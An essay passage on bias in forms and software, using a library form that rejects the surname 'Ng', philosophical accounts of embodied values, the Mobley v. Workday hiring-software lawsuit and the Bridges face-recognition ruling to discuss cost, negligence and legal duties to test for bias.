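Winner and Pitt could agree that a tall bus can't pass under a low bridge and that the form rejects Ng. They differ over how to describe this, and each description has a practical danger. Calling a form biased makes it easier to blame the computer. Pitt's view keeps attention on people, but someone who accepts it may consider the matter settled once the developer has shown she meant no harm. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias avoids the dispute because it depends on what happens to people.

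Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes take a middle position. Roughly, they think an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and it does so when people use it properly. A sea dike embodies safety in this sense. The library's form would embody tidy records but not hostility to Chinese residents, which seems accurate.

A form can support an unjust arrangement without embodying hostility. Stinson describes Liao and Huebner's account of "oppressive things", which are biased in the same direction as an oppressive social system, result from that system and help to sustain it. None of these conditions requires anyone to intend the result. Stinson's own example is a model that its designers have tuned for the highest average accuracy, a goal that strongly favors the majority's interests, whatever the designers' politics.

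### Can cost excuse leaving people out?

A company could accept all this and still deny that it did anything wrong, because no product can serve everyone. Suppose the library has £6,000 left in its budget. It can translate its website for 30 residents who read only Tigrinya or make the catalogue work properly for 30 blind residents, but not both. Either choice leaves some people out. If that were always unfair, every designer would be acting unfairly. It seems more sensible to treat leaving some people out as an ordinary decision about cost, like closing the library on Sundays.

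This is a good defence of a decision that somebody made, but a weaker one of an unstated assumption, because nobody at the library weighed Ng's need for a card against anything else. The team could argue that it would have made the same choice if it had considered the question, but that is hard to believe when allowing two-letter surnames takes a minute.

The stakes also matter. If a pub quiz app rejected her surname, "Ng", she could play under a nickname or use another app. If a housing benefit form rejected it, she might be unable to pay her rent, and she couldn't apply for the benefit anywhere else. A public body that provides the only access to an essential service therefore needs a much better reason to exclude someone than a game maker does.

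It also matters whether other products exclude the same people, which can happen when many services copy one default. Each team could correctly say that its product works for 98% of residents, even if the same 2% can't use any of the products. This is one reason to give more weight to groups that are already at a disadvantage.

A shop that chooses which website repairs to make by comparing only revenue with cost will put excluded customers with little to spend last, which can make their position worse. If the website excludes 50 customers who would each spend £200 a year, an £8,000 repair pays for itself within a year. If they would each spend £20 a year, it takes eight years, although the website excludes them just as completely.

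These considerations can conflict, as when an essential service would be very expensive to repair. Disability law deals with some of these conflicts. In Britain, organisations that serve the public must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and cost is one factor in deciding what is reasonable. In the United States, employers can refuse an accommodation that would cause them "undue hardship". Neither rule would help Ng, because a short surname isn't a disability.

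If the library does decide to leave people out, it can at least tell them. By writing "We can't yet register people without a fixed address online, so please come to the desk", the library acknowledges a decision that residents can challenge, whereas "Please enter a valid address" suggests that the resident made a mistake.

### What changes once somebody knows

Stinson uses Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence and recklessness. People are negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed, and reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable one. Before anyone complains, the library's developer is negligent at worst. If she reads Ng's complaint, understands it and leaves the rule in place for a year, she is close to reckless.

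Most of the philosophical disagreement then disappears. She knows about the harm and can prevent it, and her inaction shows how little it matters to her. She can still cite cost as a defence, but she now has to say openly which work she put first.

The problem of many hands also shrinks, because a complaint has a date and a recipient. It doesn't disappear, since the people who know about a fault may be unable to fix it. The clerk who meets Ng can't change the code, and the developer who can may never hear about her. The library could solve this by naming one person to receive such complaints, with the authority to act on them. If nobody has that job, the managers who could have created it are responsible. At the Home Office, the people who knew about a fault were closer to those who could act on it. The department released its passport photo checker after its own tests had shown that people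 with very light or very dark skin had difficulty with it.

### The case against Workday

American employment law allows disparate impact claims, which don't depend on intent. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, so an employer can keep it only if the business needs it. If an employer's application form rejected two-letter surnames, a Chinese American applicant wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude Chinese Americans, and the employer would struggle to show that the business needed the restriction.

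*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how this law applies to a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let his disparate impact claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At that stage he needed only a plausible case that the tools disadvantaged a protected group.

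Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it was a software vendor, not an employer. Lin asked its lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they would have no discriminatory intent, and on Workday's argument the law wouldn't cover the vendor. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, which is a legal example of the problem of many hands. Lin avoided this result by ruling that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

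A company that only sells a spreadsheet wouldn't be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, not screening by criteria that an employer chose. Responsibility is less clear when a vendor ships a form with a three-letter minimum and the employer never changes the setting, because each can say that the other made the choice.

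Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under the precedents that bind Lin's court, knowing that a policy will harm a group isn't the same as intending the harm. The law on intent therefore gives knowledge less weight than ordinary morality does. In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The ruling may encourage companies to test their products, since opponents can't use the results against them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a company knew.

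In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she let claims under Californian law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a full class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

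The public evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that Workday handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. Such a streak can therefore happen by luck alone, and would happen to about four of every 10,000 people who applied that many times. One person's applications also tend to succeed or fail together, because they rely on the same CV.

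Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been unsuccessful, so they would report rejections whether or not the feature made any difference. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, by group, with the feature on and off.

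Federal agencies have meanwhile abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind the case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. In a reply, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact claims work (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

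The opinion isn't a court ruling. It leaves the statute unchanged, and private claims such as Mobley's can continue, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A more immediate threat to the age claim is that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, as HR Dive notes. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.

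### A duty to find out

British law also allows discrimination claims without proof of intent. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping junk out of the library's records is a legitimate aim, but rejecting real surnames is hardly a proportionate way to achieve it when the form could ask people to confirm a short name.

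Public bodies must also meet the public sector equality duty, which requires them to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality in their work. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff, where cameras scanned passers-by in 2017 and 2018 and compared their faces with a watchlist.

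A lower court had rejected the equality argument, partly because the police had no particular reason to suspect that the software was biased when they began their trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The purpose of the duty, it held, is to make sure that a public body doesn't overlook such a possibility in the first place. South Wales Police had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex, either by testing it or through an independent check. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it didn't relieve the police of their duty. Nor did it help that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. (Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds.)

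The court ruled that the police broke the law by failing to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. The ruling is the clearest legal counterpart to the view that people can be responsible for what they should have known. It also addresses the problem of many hands, because the public body can't pass the duty on to its supplier. If a contractor had written the library's form, the library would still have to find out whose names the form rejects.

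The duty applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, not to an ordinary shop. It governs how they reach a decision, not what they decide. A police force that tests its software, finds a bias and weighs it seriously may have met the duty even if it keeps the software. Someone harmed by the bias could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim. The Home Office has promised a new regulator for police face recognition, but in November 2026 it was still only a plan, so for now it is largely up to people like Bridges to go to court if a force doesn't check for bias.
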